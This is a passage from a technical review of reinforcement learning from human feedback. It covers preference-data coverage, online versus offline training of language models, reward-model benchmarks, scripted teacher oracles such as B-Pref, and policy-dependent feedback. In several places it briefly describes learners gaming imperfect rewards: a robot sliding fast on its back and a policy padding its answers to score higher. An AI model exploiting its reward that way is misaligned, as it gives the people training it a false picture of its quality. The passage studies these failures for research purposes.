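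The choice of questions matters most when answers are scarce. Yang and colleagues allowed only ten comparisons per task. They chose pairs of stored trajectories that would most help identify the best policy, and ignored uncertainty about behaviour that no good policy would show. On a robot peg-insertion task, this raised the score from 14 with random pairs to 79, with the rest of the training unchanged. A benchmark that gives every method the same questions can't detect such a difference.

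Both experiments still chose among stored clips. A learner with a live teacher can try a new behaviour to ask about it. It also has to deal with policy-dependent feedback, where a person's opinion of an action changes with how the learner has been behaving, while a recorded answer stays the same.

### The coverage argument

Coverage is how far the recorded behaviour includes what the learner will come to do. The argument that poor coverage makes recorded feedback unreliable has four premises:

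1. Human labels constrain a reward model only through the clips that people compared.
2. Several reward models can fit those labels equally well and still disagree about behaviour outside the clips.
3. Training pushes the learner towards whatever its reward model scores highly, and this may lie outside the clips.
4. A fixed record has no answer about such behaviour, and no teacher is available to give one.

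If all four hold, a learner can settle on behaviour that people would reject, and further training on the same record won't expose the mistake.

Suppose a robot's speed and upright posture always have the same score in the record, so that on a scale from 0 to 10, a robot with a speed of 8 also has a posture of 8. A reward model that counts only speed then gives each recorded clip the same total as one that counts only posture, so the two fit every label equally well. Another 20,000 labels on clips like these wouldn't help tell the two models apart.

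Then a learner starts to slide fast on its back, with a speed of 9 and a posture of 1. A live teacher compares this with an ordinary walk that has 5 for both. The speed model predicts a 98% chance that the teacher will prefer the slide, and the posture model predicts 2%, by the Bradley-Terry formula. If the teacher picks the walk, that one answer is nearly enough to decide between the models, because it was about 55 times as probable under the posture model as under the speed model. It was still 14 times as probable if people answer at random a tenth of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed.

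Uni-RLHF's rules for Walker2d put a normal gait ahead of distance. But the rules aren't part of the reward model's training data, so the model can learn this priority only if some labelled pair shows a fast robot with a bad gait next to a slower robot that walks well.

The third premise depends on how the learner trains. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the stored actions, so a robot trained by Uni-RLHF's method is unlikely to start sliding if no recorded robot ever slid. This stops it from discovering behaviour that is missing from the data, whether good or bad. The premise applies fully when a learner practises freely against a reward model fitted to old labels, which is how the endless Pong rallies arose in the experiment by Christiano and colleagues.

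### The coverage ratio and what theory proves

A simple ratio measures how badly a record covers a given behaviour:

coverage ratio = share of the learner's behaviour / share of the recorded behaviour

If sliding appears in 0.1% of recorded clips and 50% of the learner's, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. A dataset the size of Uni-RLHF's has 2,000 comparisons per task, or 4,000 clips. If these are a random sample of the recorded clips, about four would show a slide, and there is a 2% chance that none would. The reward model would then have to score half of the learner's behaviour based on about four examples. A live teacher who compared 20 pairs of the learner's own clips would see about 20 slides.

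Theorists use ratios like this to limit how far a policy trained on stored data can fall short of the best possible one. Yang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Without constants and logarithms, it is:

shortfall ≤ √(C / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κd / (K(1 − γ)))

N is the size of the stored dataset and K is the number of comparisons. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, d measures how varied the possible reward functions are, and κ depends on the formula that turns rewards into choices. The coverage coefficient C compares the learner's errors in predicting long-run reward on the new policy's behaviour with its errors on the stored data, and it never exceeds the largest coverage ratio over all situations and actions.

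Poor coverage therefore weakens the guarantee. With a coefficient of 500, the first term is about 22 times as large as with a coefficient of 1, and the dataset would have to be 500 times as big to make up for it. If the policy does something that is not in the record, the ratio is infinite and no longer limits C.

The theorem doesn't prove that such a learner will fail. C may be much smaller than the ratio if what the learner has learned about recorded situations also holds in new ones. A robot trained only on red doors may open a blue one without trouble.

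The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a benchmark with fixed labels. Its second term, for errors in the learned preferences, contains no coverage coefficient because the procedure that Yang and colleagues analyse can collect new preference labels. It picks two policies whose merits are uncertain, samples a new trajectory from each and obtains a label for which is better. A method restricted to recorded labels can't fill gaps in the record this way.

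### Learning tasks that the stored data never showed

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) reports results that seem to contradict the coverage argument. Its dataset contained trajectories of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open space, none of which made a full circuit. One of the researchers compared short clips from these trajectories and preferred those that went anticlockwise. The policy trained on these preferences circled the space anticlockwise for as long as it ran. The same trajectories also produced policies that circled clockwise or traced the shape of a 2 or a Z. In a small study in Shin's longer 2023 paper, all six participants successfully taught the circuit.

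This is good evidence that a record can be useful for tasks other than those it was made for, but every part of the circuit was already in the data. Some recorded robot had moved right along the bottom, another had moved up the right-hand side, and so on. The learner had to join these pieces, which offline algorithms can do wherever one piece ends in a situation where another begins.

The coverage ratio supports the same conclusion if it counts situations and actions instead of whole trajectories. Suppose that movement in the right direction along each of the four sides makes up 5% of the recorded steps. A circling robot spends 25% of its time on each side, so the ratio is only 5. The ratio would be infinite if it counted whole circuits, because the record contains the steps of a circuit but no complete one.

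A second experiment used CartPole, in which a cart must move to keep the pole on top of it upright. The recorded data came from 1,000 runs of random movement. Shin trained three policies on it, one to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counterclockwise, and counted how many of 200 steps showed the desired behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steps in the recorded data | Steps after training |
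|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

Each behaviour was already common in the random runs, from 12% of steps for balancing to 36% for spinning anticlockwise. Training made the behaviours two to five times as common. These increases were all less than fivefold, so the coverage argument also implies that the learner should have been able to achieve them.

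The robot sliding on its back also combines things from the record, but it is a harder case. Some recorded robots moved fast and others lay down, but none did both at once, so rearranging recorded steps cannot produce this behaviour. The reward model has to predict how people would feel about it without a recorded example, and the two models in the example give different predictions. Neither of Shin's experiments tests this kind of case or includes behaviour that is absent from the record altogether.

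The circuit experiment also relied on a person answering new questions about old clips with the new task in mind, which Uni-RLHF's datasets don't offer. Labels that someone had already given for reaching a goal quickly would not have taught the robot to circle. The experiment supports reusing recorded behaviour for new tasks, but it doesn't show that old judgements can be reused as well.

For behaviour that a dataset lacks, a live teacher may be the only option. Uni-RLHF's software can also collect live feedback, and Yuan and colleagues used it to teach a simulated walker to do repeated front flips. The walker first tried out varied movements for 20,000 steps. After that, the system sent people 20 pairs of clips of the walker's recent behaviour to compare every 10,000 steps. People made 200 comparisons in all, a tenth of the number in each recorded dataset. Yuan and colleagues did not run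 the same task with recorded labels, but a record of ordinary walking would have held few clips resembling a flip.

### Online and offline training of language models

Language models allow a more controlled test of coverage, because researchers can save everything an online learner wrote and then train an offline learner on it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did this with four public sets of human preferences. Two concerned helpful and harmless answers, one summaries, and one came from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

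A large model fitted to the human choices stood in for the human raters and relabelled all the stored pairs. Both methods started from these labels. The offline method trained the policy on the stored pairs. The online method first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. The policy then generated new pairs of answers, the smaller model picked the better answer in each, and the policy learned from that choice. The two methods had the same training objective and differed only in where the answers came from.

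The researchers compared policies whose answers differed equally from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence, so that a method wouldn't look better merely because it was trained harder. At the same distance, the online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers searched over several settings for the offline method but used only one for the online method, which gave the offline method an advantage.

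The online learner received no new judgements from the large model, so live feedback can't explain its advantage. Both methods had the same recorded labels, but the online method used them more effectively by applying them to the policy's current answers. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the online methods did get fresh answers from the simulated teacher, so their much larger advantage may have more than one cause.

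Tang and colleagues then tested whether coverage explained the gap. They saved all the answer pairs from an online run, shuffled them and gave them to an offline learner. Although it had the same data as the online learner, it did little better than before on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Chat Arena, it almost caught up. In the original order, the same data would have reproduced the online run step for step. Only heavy shuffling did harm. It seems to matter that the learner sees answers close to those it would currently write.

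An offline learner trained on pairs of responses from a fully trained, high-scoring online policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Training on pairs generated by the starting model worked better, although those responses were of lower quality.

These results count against a simple version of the coverage argument, in which a big enough record would make live interaction unnecessary. They also support the argument's third premise. As the online policy moved away from the stored answers, the smaller preference model's judgments matched the large model's less and less often. After a certain point, further training with either method made the policy worse by the large model's judgments. A live teacher could have helped by judging the answers that the smaller model was getting wrong.

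The policies had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a model stood in for people throughout. There doesn't seem to be an equally controlled comparison from 2025 or 2026 with human raters and current models.

### Accuracy on stored preferences and the trained policy

Training a language model with a new reward model is expensive, so developers often test the reward model on a stored set of answers first. The test counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer marked as better. The test is useful only if a reward model that does well on it also produces a good policy.

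Tang and colleagues found early evidence that a policy's accuracy at picking the better of two stored answers might not predict how well it writes its own. This accuracy can be measured because the probabilities a policy gives to two answers imply a preference between them. Offline policies picked the better answer 60% to 70% of the time and online policies less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had little connection with the quality of the answers they wrote.

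*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined the connection for reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The labels depend mainly on whether an answer is factually right, is safe or follows its instructions, and they were checked using programs, language models and people.

The first experiment used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers, here 16, and the reward model picks one. The reward models' scores on the stored test correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked. The second used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring above about 50 all produced roughly equally good ones. A developer choosing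 a reward model for PPO would therefore learn little from the difference between scores of 50 and 68.

Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy when the two had different starting points, such as Llama Instruct for one and Tulu for the other, even though both of these descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. A partial explanation is that PPO keeps changing the policy's answers, and a stored test can't include the ones it will write later. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only rates the kind of answer that the model already writes.

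*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar accuracy on three stored tests. Each was then used to train a copy of the same smaller model. The predicted reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The RRM-32B policy's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. This single comparison shows that stored tests can miss a serious fault, but not how often they do.

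*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) identifies one such fault. In general, better reward models scored higher on the original RewardBench, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and the policy did better on ArenaHard, a test using difficult prompts. Stored pairs won't reveal that a reward model favours long answers unless they include answers as long as those the policy eventually writes.

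Results are less encouraging where people differ in what they want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Reward models' rankings on this test correlated at 0.26 with their rankings in best-of-N sampling and at 0.37 with their rankings after PPO. For two older preference sets adapted for the same purpose, the correlations were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14. All these values are odd multiples of 1/35, which suggests the comparison covered only six reward models. With so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study can't establish that any of the three tests predicts the trained policy's performance, or that one predicts it better than another.

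Malik and colleagues still recommend stored tests for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling. For PPO, they advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model.

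## Scripted oracles that answer from a known reward

A scripted oracle computes each answer from a reward function, so it can label any behaviour the learner produces, instantly and as often as the experimenter likes. But someone has to write that function before training begins, and if it counts only speed, the oracle will always prefer a robot that slides on its back to one that walks normally, as long as the slide is faster.

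### Why B-Pref uses programs as teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark that later researchers have often reused, around scripted oracles that answer from a known reward. They agree that real human feedback would be ideal, but say that people are too slow for researchers to test candidate algorithms quickly. They add that a person's reward function can't be observed directly, so there would be no exact standard for scoring the learner.

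B-Pref allows up to 20,000 comparisons in one run on its robot-arm tasks. A person working at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need 17 to 28 hours to answer them, and Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times.

To avoid the cost of human feedback, earlier researchers had used a program that always picks the clip with more reward. Lee and colleagues thought this was unrealistic because people make mistakes and can be short-sighted, so they built such flaws into the program.

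The benchmark has four tasks. A two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged one (Quadruped) have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The learner receives measurements such as joint positions instead of camera images, and the reward function gives partial credit at every step. Lee and colleagues chose this set-up so that problems with vision or exploration wouldn't obscure the effect of the feedback.

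### The six teachers

All six teachers are the same program with different settings. Given two clips, it works as follows:

1. If both clips earn less than a skip threshold, it gives no answer.
2. If their totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with the probability below.
4. It reverses this choice with probability ε.

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βV(A)) / (exp(βV(A)) + exp(βV(B)))

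V(A) = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) × r_t

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. When β is 0, the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows, its answers approach perfect consistency. The discount γ makes the teacher give more weight to later steps. The last of the clip's H steps counts in full, and each earlier step counts γ times as much as the one after it.

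| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Picks at random, favouring the higher total |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

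Suppose a robot walks well and then stumbles in clip A, earning rewards of 3, 3 and 0, and earns 1, 1 and 3 in clip B. The totals are 6 and 5, so Oracle always picks A. Stoc picks A 73% of the time, because the difference is 1.

If the noisy teacher is also short-sighted, with γ = 0.5, clip A is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0 = 2.25 and clip B is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.75, so the teacher picks A only 18% of the time. B-Pref's own Myopic teacher discounts less, with γ = 0.9, and has no randomness. For this teacher, the clips are worth 5.13 and 4.71, so it still picks A. In B-Pref's 50-step walking clips, however, the same discount puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps.

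The two thresholds change with the learner because each is a tenth of the total reward the current policy averages over a stretch as long as the clip. If that average is 6 for three steps, the tie threshold is 0.6 and the Equal teacher picks A. Once the average reaches 12, the threshold is 1.2 and the teacher calls the same two clips a tie.

Lee and colleagues made the thresholds adjustable because each task has its own scale of reward, but they kept β at 1 for Stoc on every task. If a task's designer had multiplied all the rewards by ten, Stoc would pick A more than 99.99% of the time instead of 73%. Stoc is therefore noisier on some tasks than on others, which makes a method's results with it hard to compare across tasks.

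### Results with imperfect teachers

B-Pref scores a method against ordinary training on the true reward:

normalised return = average return after learning from preferences / average return after learning from the true reward

A score of 1 means that training on preferences worked as well as training on the reward function. For the robot arm, the benchmark uses the share of attempts that succeed.

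Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with PPO as its reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE instead uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from old experience, and it recalculates the reward for all of that experience whenever the reward model changes. Both began by exploring without any reward, to give the teacher varied movements to compare. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, by a wide margin with the robot arm.

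Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never name the wrong winner. They often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues tried Christiano and colleagues' correction for 10% random answers, but it barely helped PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher on Walker. One reason may be that random answers are right half the time, so the correction allows for only 5% wrong answers, while this teacher gave 10%.

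On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, Skip and Equal produced better learners than Oracle did, probably partly because Oracle names a winner however small the difference. If two clips earn 20.0 and 20.1, Oracle's answer trains the reward model towards the same certainty as if they had earned 5 and 35. A tie trains it to rate the clips about equally, which is more accurate.

On Quadruped, PEBBLE learned more from pairs the reward model was uncertain about than from random pairs, even though the Equal teacher called more of them ties. Pairs chosen for variety did no better than random ones. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the best way to choose pairs in B-Pref depended on the teacher.

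Researchers who tune a method on a perfect oracle may therefore pick the wrong settings for any other teacher. They also can't assume their score is the best the method could achieve, because on Quadruped a teacher that sometimes declined to choose was more useful than the perfect oracle.

### Errors that B-Pref leaves out

Once a benchmark includes flawed teachers, researchers can design methods for those particular flaws. *RIME* (2024) introduced a method for handling wrong labels and reused B-Pref's teachers, including Mistake. The method compares each label with the reward model's prediction, reverses the most implausible labels and ignores the other implausible ones.

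This method works well when mistakes are equally likely on every pair. It measures how surprising a label is by −ln(p), where p is the probability the reward model gave to that label. Suppose the model gives the better clip a probability of 98% in one pair and 55% in another. In the first pair, the right label scores 0.02 and the wrong one 3.9, so a mistake is easy to detect. In the second, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, which are hard to tell apart. People presumably make most of their mistakes on pairs like the second.

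Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on mistakes that depend on what is in the clips. They reversed between 10% and 40% of a perfect scripted teacher's answers. Different tests targeted pairs of clips that looked alike, pairs with very different forces at the joints, or pairs that the reward model could barely separate. With 10% wrong answers, these targeted mistakes did more damage than random ones in 83% of cases on three walking and running tasks. On HalfCheetah with 30% wrong answers, RIME reached 473 with random mistakes and 182 when the mistakes fell on the pairs its reward model rated closest.

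The scripted teacher in that last test is harsher than a human would be. People who can't tell two clips apart guess, and are right about half the time, but the scripted teacher got all of the closest pairs wrong. Its mistakes also tracked the learner's reward model, which a person can't see.

Li and colleagues then compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that have no defence against wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah settings, 37% of the Walker settings and 44% of the Quadruped settings. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first in 25% of settings, so RIME's filter seems to have done harm in HalfCheetah but still helped in Walker and Quadruped.

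Mistakes on similar clips can also do little harm. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that takes images as well as text, as the teacher on CartPole. The smallest version got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly on pairs of nearly identical images. The learner scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of wrong answers was spread at random. In a harder task, where a robot arm has to knock a ball into a goal, the three versions got between 30% and 46% wrong, and none of them taught the robot to do it. B-Pref's single mistake rate can't account for these differences, because the harm depends on which answers are wrong.

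### The case for and against a known reward

A scripted oracle needs a reward function, so the benchmark can include only tasks that already have one. These tasks need human feedback least, which is why BASALT's organisers looked for tasks without a reward function. For example, an oracle can teach a robot to walk at a set speed, but it can't teach the robot to walk in a way that people find graceful unless a programmer first writes a reward function for gracefulness.

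The oracle's basic rule may also misrepresent how people choose, even with no errors added. B-Pref's teachers compare the rewards within each clip, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier research in which regret predicted people's choices better. Regret is roughly the reward lost by not making the best choices. Suppose clip A earned 6 when perfect play would have earned 9, and clip B earned 5 when 5 was the most possible. Their regrets are 3 and 0, so a teacher comparing rewards would pick A, while one comparing regret would pick B.

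The two rules give the same answer when both trajectories have the same start and end states and actions have predictable results, because perfect play would earn the same reward in both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore uses a simulated teacher that compares whole trajectories and labels them by regret. B-Pref's clips can start anywhere, so the rules can give different answers.

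People also think about what the learner will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities affected people's preferences. For example, someone might prefer that a robot take a short path along a ledge if they think it never slips, but prefer the long way round if they have seen it slip. B-Pref's settings can't reproduce this effect because the program uses only rewards.

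Shah's worry about tuning on the hidden reward also applies to B-Pref. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each task. PEBBLE's learning rate, for instance, was five times as high on Walker as on Quadruped.

An automatic success check can also influence how much feedback a method is given. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) let a small image-and-text model answer most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to an oracle. Their method needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers than PEBBLE. To choose the number of answers for each task, they ran PEBBLE with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 and looked for the smallest that gave a success rate above 50%. The saving may well be real, but a team without an automatic success check couldn't choose its budget this way.

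The main reply to these objections is that a known reward allows exact measurement. When a learner taught by people does badly, the fault could lie with the teachers, the clips or the algorithm. With a scripted oracle, a researcher can raise the mistake rate from 0 to 10%, change nothing else and repeat the run until the effect is clear. This is why Lee and colleagues gave each of their teachers only one flaw. Because they knew the true reward, they could also plot the learned reward against it step by step, and they found the two reasonably well aligned. Li and colleagues likewise needed the true reward to calculate that Qwen got 46% of its answers wrong.

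This is a strong case for using oracles to find out why an algorithm works or fails, but a much weaker one for using them to predict how it will do with people. Tuning is the easiest problem to fix, since a benchmark could require researchers to choose settings on some tasks and use the same settings on others. Adding more kinds of mistake to the oracle also helps, but somebody still has to think of them. Neither change lets the benchmark include tasks that lack a reward function.

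### Oracles adjusted to real users

Researchers can measure the flaws in human feedback instead of inventing them. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) begins with a review of 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. Thirteen used oracles, and three of those did not test their methods with people. Most of the oracles were perfect, although 11 of the 18 papers acknowledged that people behave differently.

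Huang and colleagues describe a teacher who responds "good" or "bad" to a robot's actions by five numbers:

- **Frequency:** the share of actions that get a response.
- **Delay:** the time between an action and the response.
- **Strictness:** how good an action has to be to earn approval.
- **Bias:** how much more or less often the teacher approves than the robot's performance warrants.
- **Accuracy:** the share of actions that get the same response a perfect oracle would give.

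One experiment varied the properties of an oracle's feedback one at a time in a simple taxi game. Rarer, later or less accurate feedback slowed the learner down. Bias made little difference by the end of training unless the oracle gave only approval. Strictness had a large effect, and the learner never learned the task if the oracle accepted poor enough actions.

They then measured how 22 people gave feedback to a robot arm as it tried to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. About half the participants left some actions without a response, everybody took time to react, and 90% leaned slightly towards approval. Participants also used sliders to set the five numbers so that an oracle would behave as they thought they had. Their settings for bias matched their behaviour fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63. There was no significant match for delay, strictness or accuracy, so asking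 people how they teach is a poor substitute for measuring it.

Two of the measures need care. Accuracy compares each response with a single best action, so a teacher who approves an equally good alternative gets marked wrong. Most people's strictness came out between 50% and 70%, which Huang and colleagues interpret as leniency, but their formula doesn't separate strict teachers from lenient ones:

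strictness = ½ × (average rank of approved actions + average of (1 − rank) for disapproved actions)

The best action has rank 1 and the worst has rank 0. If a robot takes each of five actions equally often, a teacher who approves only the best action scores 81%, as does one who approves everything except the worst. A teacher who answers at random scores 50%, so a score of 60% could come from a teacher who was confused or inattentive rather than lenient.

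Huang and colleagues did not train a robot with the adjusted oracles and compare it with one taught by the same people. Measured flaws are a better starting point than invented ones, but that comparison would be needed to show that measured flaws make a benchmark's results more realistic.

### Teachers with different expertise

B-Pref uses one teacher at a time, while a real project may collect answers from dozens of people who know about different things. How far a learner should trust an answer then depends on who gave it and what the question was, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the expertise problem.

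They extended B-Pref with four simulated teachers, each specialising in one region of the robot's possible states. A teacher's β is highest for clips in that region and falls towards 0 further away. For the clips worth 6 and 5, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a teacher with β = 0.1 does so 52% of the time, little better than guessing.

PEBBLE scored 259 on Walker with a random teacher and 890 with the teacher that had the highest β. On a cart-and-pole task, the score rose from 396 to 756. The Walker gain is clear, but the cart-and-pole scores varied too much between runs for five runs to establish a gain.

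Some pairs fall outside every teacher's speciality, for instance when the two clips come from different regions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by asking teachers to compare similar clips. This raised the Walker score to 950 but lowered the cart score to 580, perhaps because similar clips give the reward model little to learn from.

In these experiments the program read each teacher's β directly, which is impossible with people. The 890 is best understood as a target for methods that must infer who is good at what from the answers alone. Scripted benchmarks are good for setting such a target because with real people nobody would know how much expertise there was to exploit.

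### Default oracles in 2025 and 2026

Oracles that use the true reward are still common. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses a noisy one by default, citing ease of experiment and reproducibility. It also tests other simulated flaws, and finds that the learned skills become much less useful for new tasks when more than half the feedback is wrong. Li and colleagues also started from the true reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* turns the true return into ratings by sorting trajectories into bands, and adds a study with eight people. It cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than themselves.

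The main alternative is to ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, call the idealised scripted teacher unrealistic and have such a model compare clips of a robot arm instead. The model often declines to answer when two clips look alike, so their method estimates the chance of an answer before asking:

value of a question = chance that the model answers × expected information from the answer

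Their robot succeeded in about 88% of attempts across six simulated tasks, compared with 65% for an earlier method that also used a vision-language model as the teacher. They also trained a real two-armed robot on three tasks this way. The teacher needs only a description of the task, so this approach can be used for tasks that have no reward function.

Using a model to answer gives up some of the advantages of a script. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, took about five seconds per question, no faster than Christiano and colleagues' contractors, though a laboratory can run many questions at once. The answers are also no longer guaranteed to be correct. When Wu and colleagues used the earlier method's prompt, their model tended to favour whichever clip came second, a flaw that none of B-Pref's six teachers has.

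## Teachers who change their feedback as the learner changes

B-Pref's scripted teachers choose between two clips based on the rewards in them. A human teacher may also consider how the learner has been behaving. A dog owner might praise a puppy for sitting at the third command, and a year later scold the same dog for needing three. This policy-dependent feedback is a problem for recorded feedback even when the record has perfect coverage, because the record may pair exactly what the learner has just done with an answer the person would no longer give.

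### The virtual-dog experiment

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people change their feedback as the learner changes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing (at 0), praise and treats.

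A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw an example of each and learned which kind of dog they had. They then watched it walk to the goal three times.

The dog followed a script, so the ratings did not affect its behaviour. On the first two walks, one group saw bad behaviour, another saw alright behaviour and the third saw good behaviour. On the third walk, all three groups saw alright behaviour. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of that walk, which was the same step from the same square in every group.

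| First two walks | Third walk, by comparison | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05 |
| Alright | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05 |

The last column comes from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether ratings tend to fall on one side of zero. The three groups differed significantly (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann-Whitney tests, the group that had watched a bad dog differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

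The paper doesn't report how many people took part. Its means, standard deviations and test results suggest about 15 to 20 people per group, so the averages are imprecise. But the 28-point gap between the first two groups is larger than the standard deviation within either. The first group's mean is well below its median, which suggests that a minority of that group punished the step even though the dog had improved.

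Earlier researchers found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue could explain that, but it is a poor explanation here because all three groups rated the step at the same point in the session. The design can't show whether people reacted to the behaviour they had watched or to the label on their dog.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's ratings resemble a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

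A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward, so it is the average of the Q values in s, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than what the learner usually does in that situation.

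Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the learner already behaves perfectly everywhere else. The advantages then depend on which action it usually takes:

| Learner's usual action | V | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action gets +5 if the learner usually takes the worst one and −5 if it usually takes the best.

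This model only partly fits the dog ratings. It correctly predicts approval from people whose dog had been bad and disapproval from those whose dog had been good. But it predicts a rating of zero from people whose dog had been alright all along, who gave the lowest mean rating of the three groups. They may have compared the dog with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past behaviour, or they may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored their feedback on two walks.

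Policy-dependent feedback also lets people use three strategies from animal training, all of which MacGlashan and colleagues derive from the advantage function. With diminishing returns, the trainer gradually stops praising a good action as the learner adopts it, just as the best action's advantage falls from +10 to 0. The trainer can therefore taper off without having to declare the training over. Differential feedback means reacting more strongly to bigger improvements. A learner that usually takes the worst action gets +10 for the best action and only +5 for the middle one, so it can learn what matters most. Policy shaping means praising an imperfect action while it is still an improvement and punishing it later, so the feedback for the middle action changes from +5 to −5. This gives the learner a direction to improve in even if it has never tried the best action.

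### How COACH and TAMER use ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), to learn from such feedback. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each choice was than expected. COACH puts a person in the critic's place. After a rating f, it changes the policy's settings θ as follows:

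change in θ = α × f × (gradient of π(a | s)) / π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes the action, its gradient is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and a rating of zero leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by the probability gives rare actions a larger update to compensate for how seldom the teacher sees them. If the ratings equal the advantages, COACH reaches a policy that no small change can improve.

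TAMER, an older algorithm by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the rating for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It assumes that the right rating for an action stays the same, which is untrue of a teacher who uses diminishing returns. Suppose TAMER predicts 8 for standing still and 5 for moving forward, and the teacher, now satisfied, gives a mild +1 for standing still. If TAMER moves its prediction halfway towards the new rating, the 8 drops to 4.5, and the praise causes the robot to move forward instead. The same +1 would have made COACH more likely to stand still.

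MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it with TAMER, giving it many rapid rewards for staying put when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they put both objects in view, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

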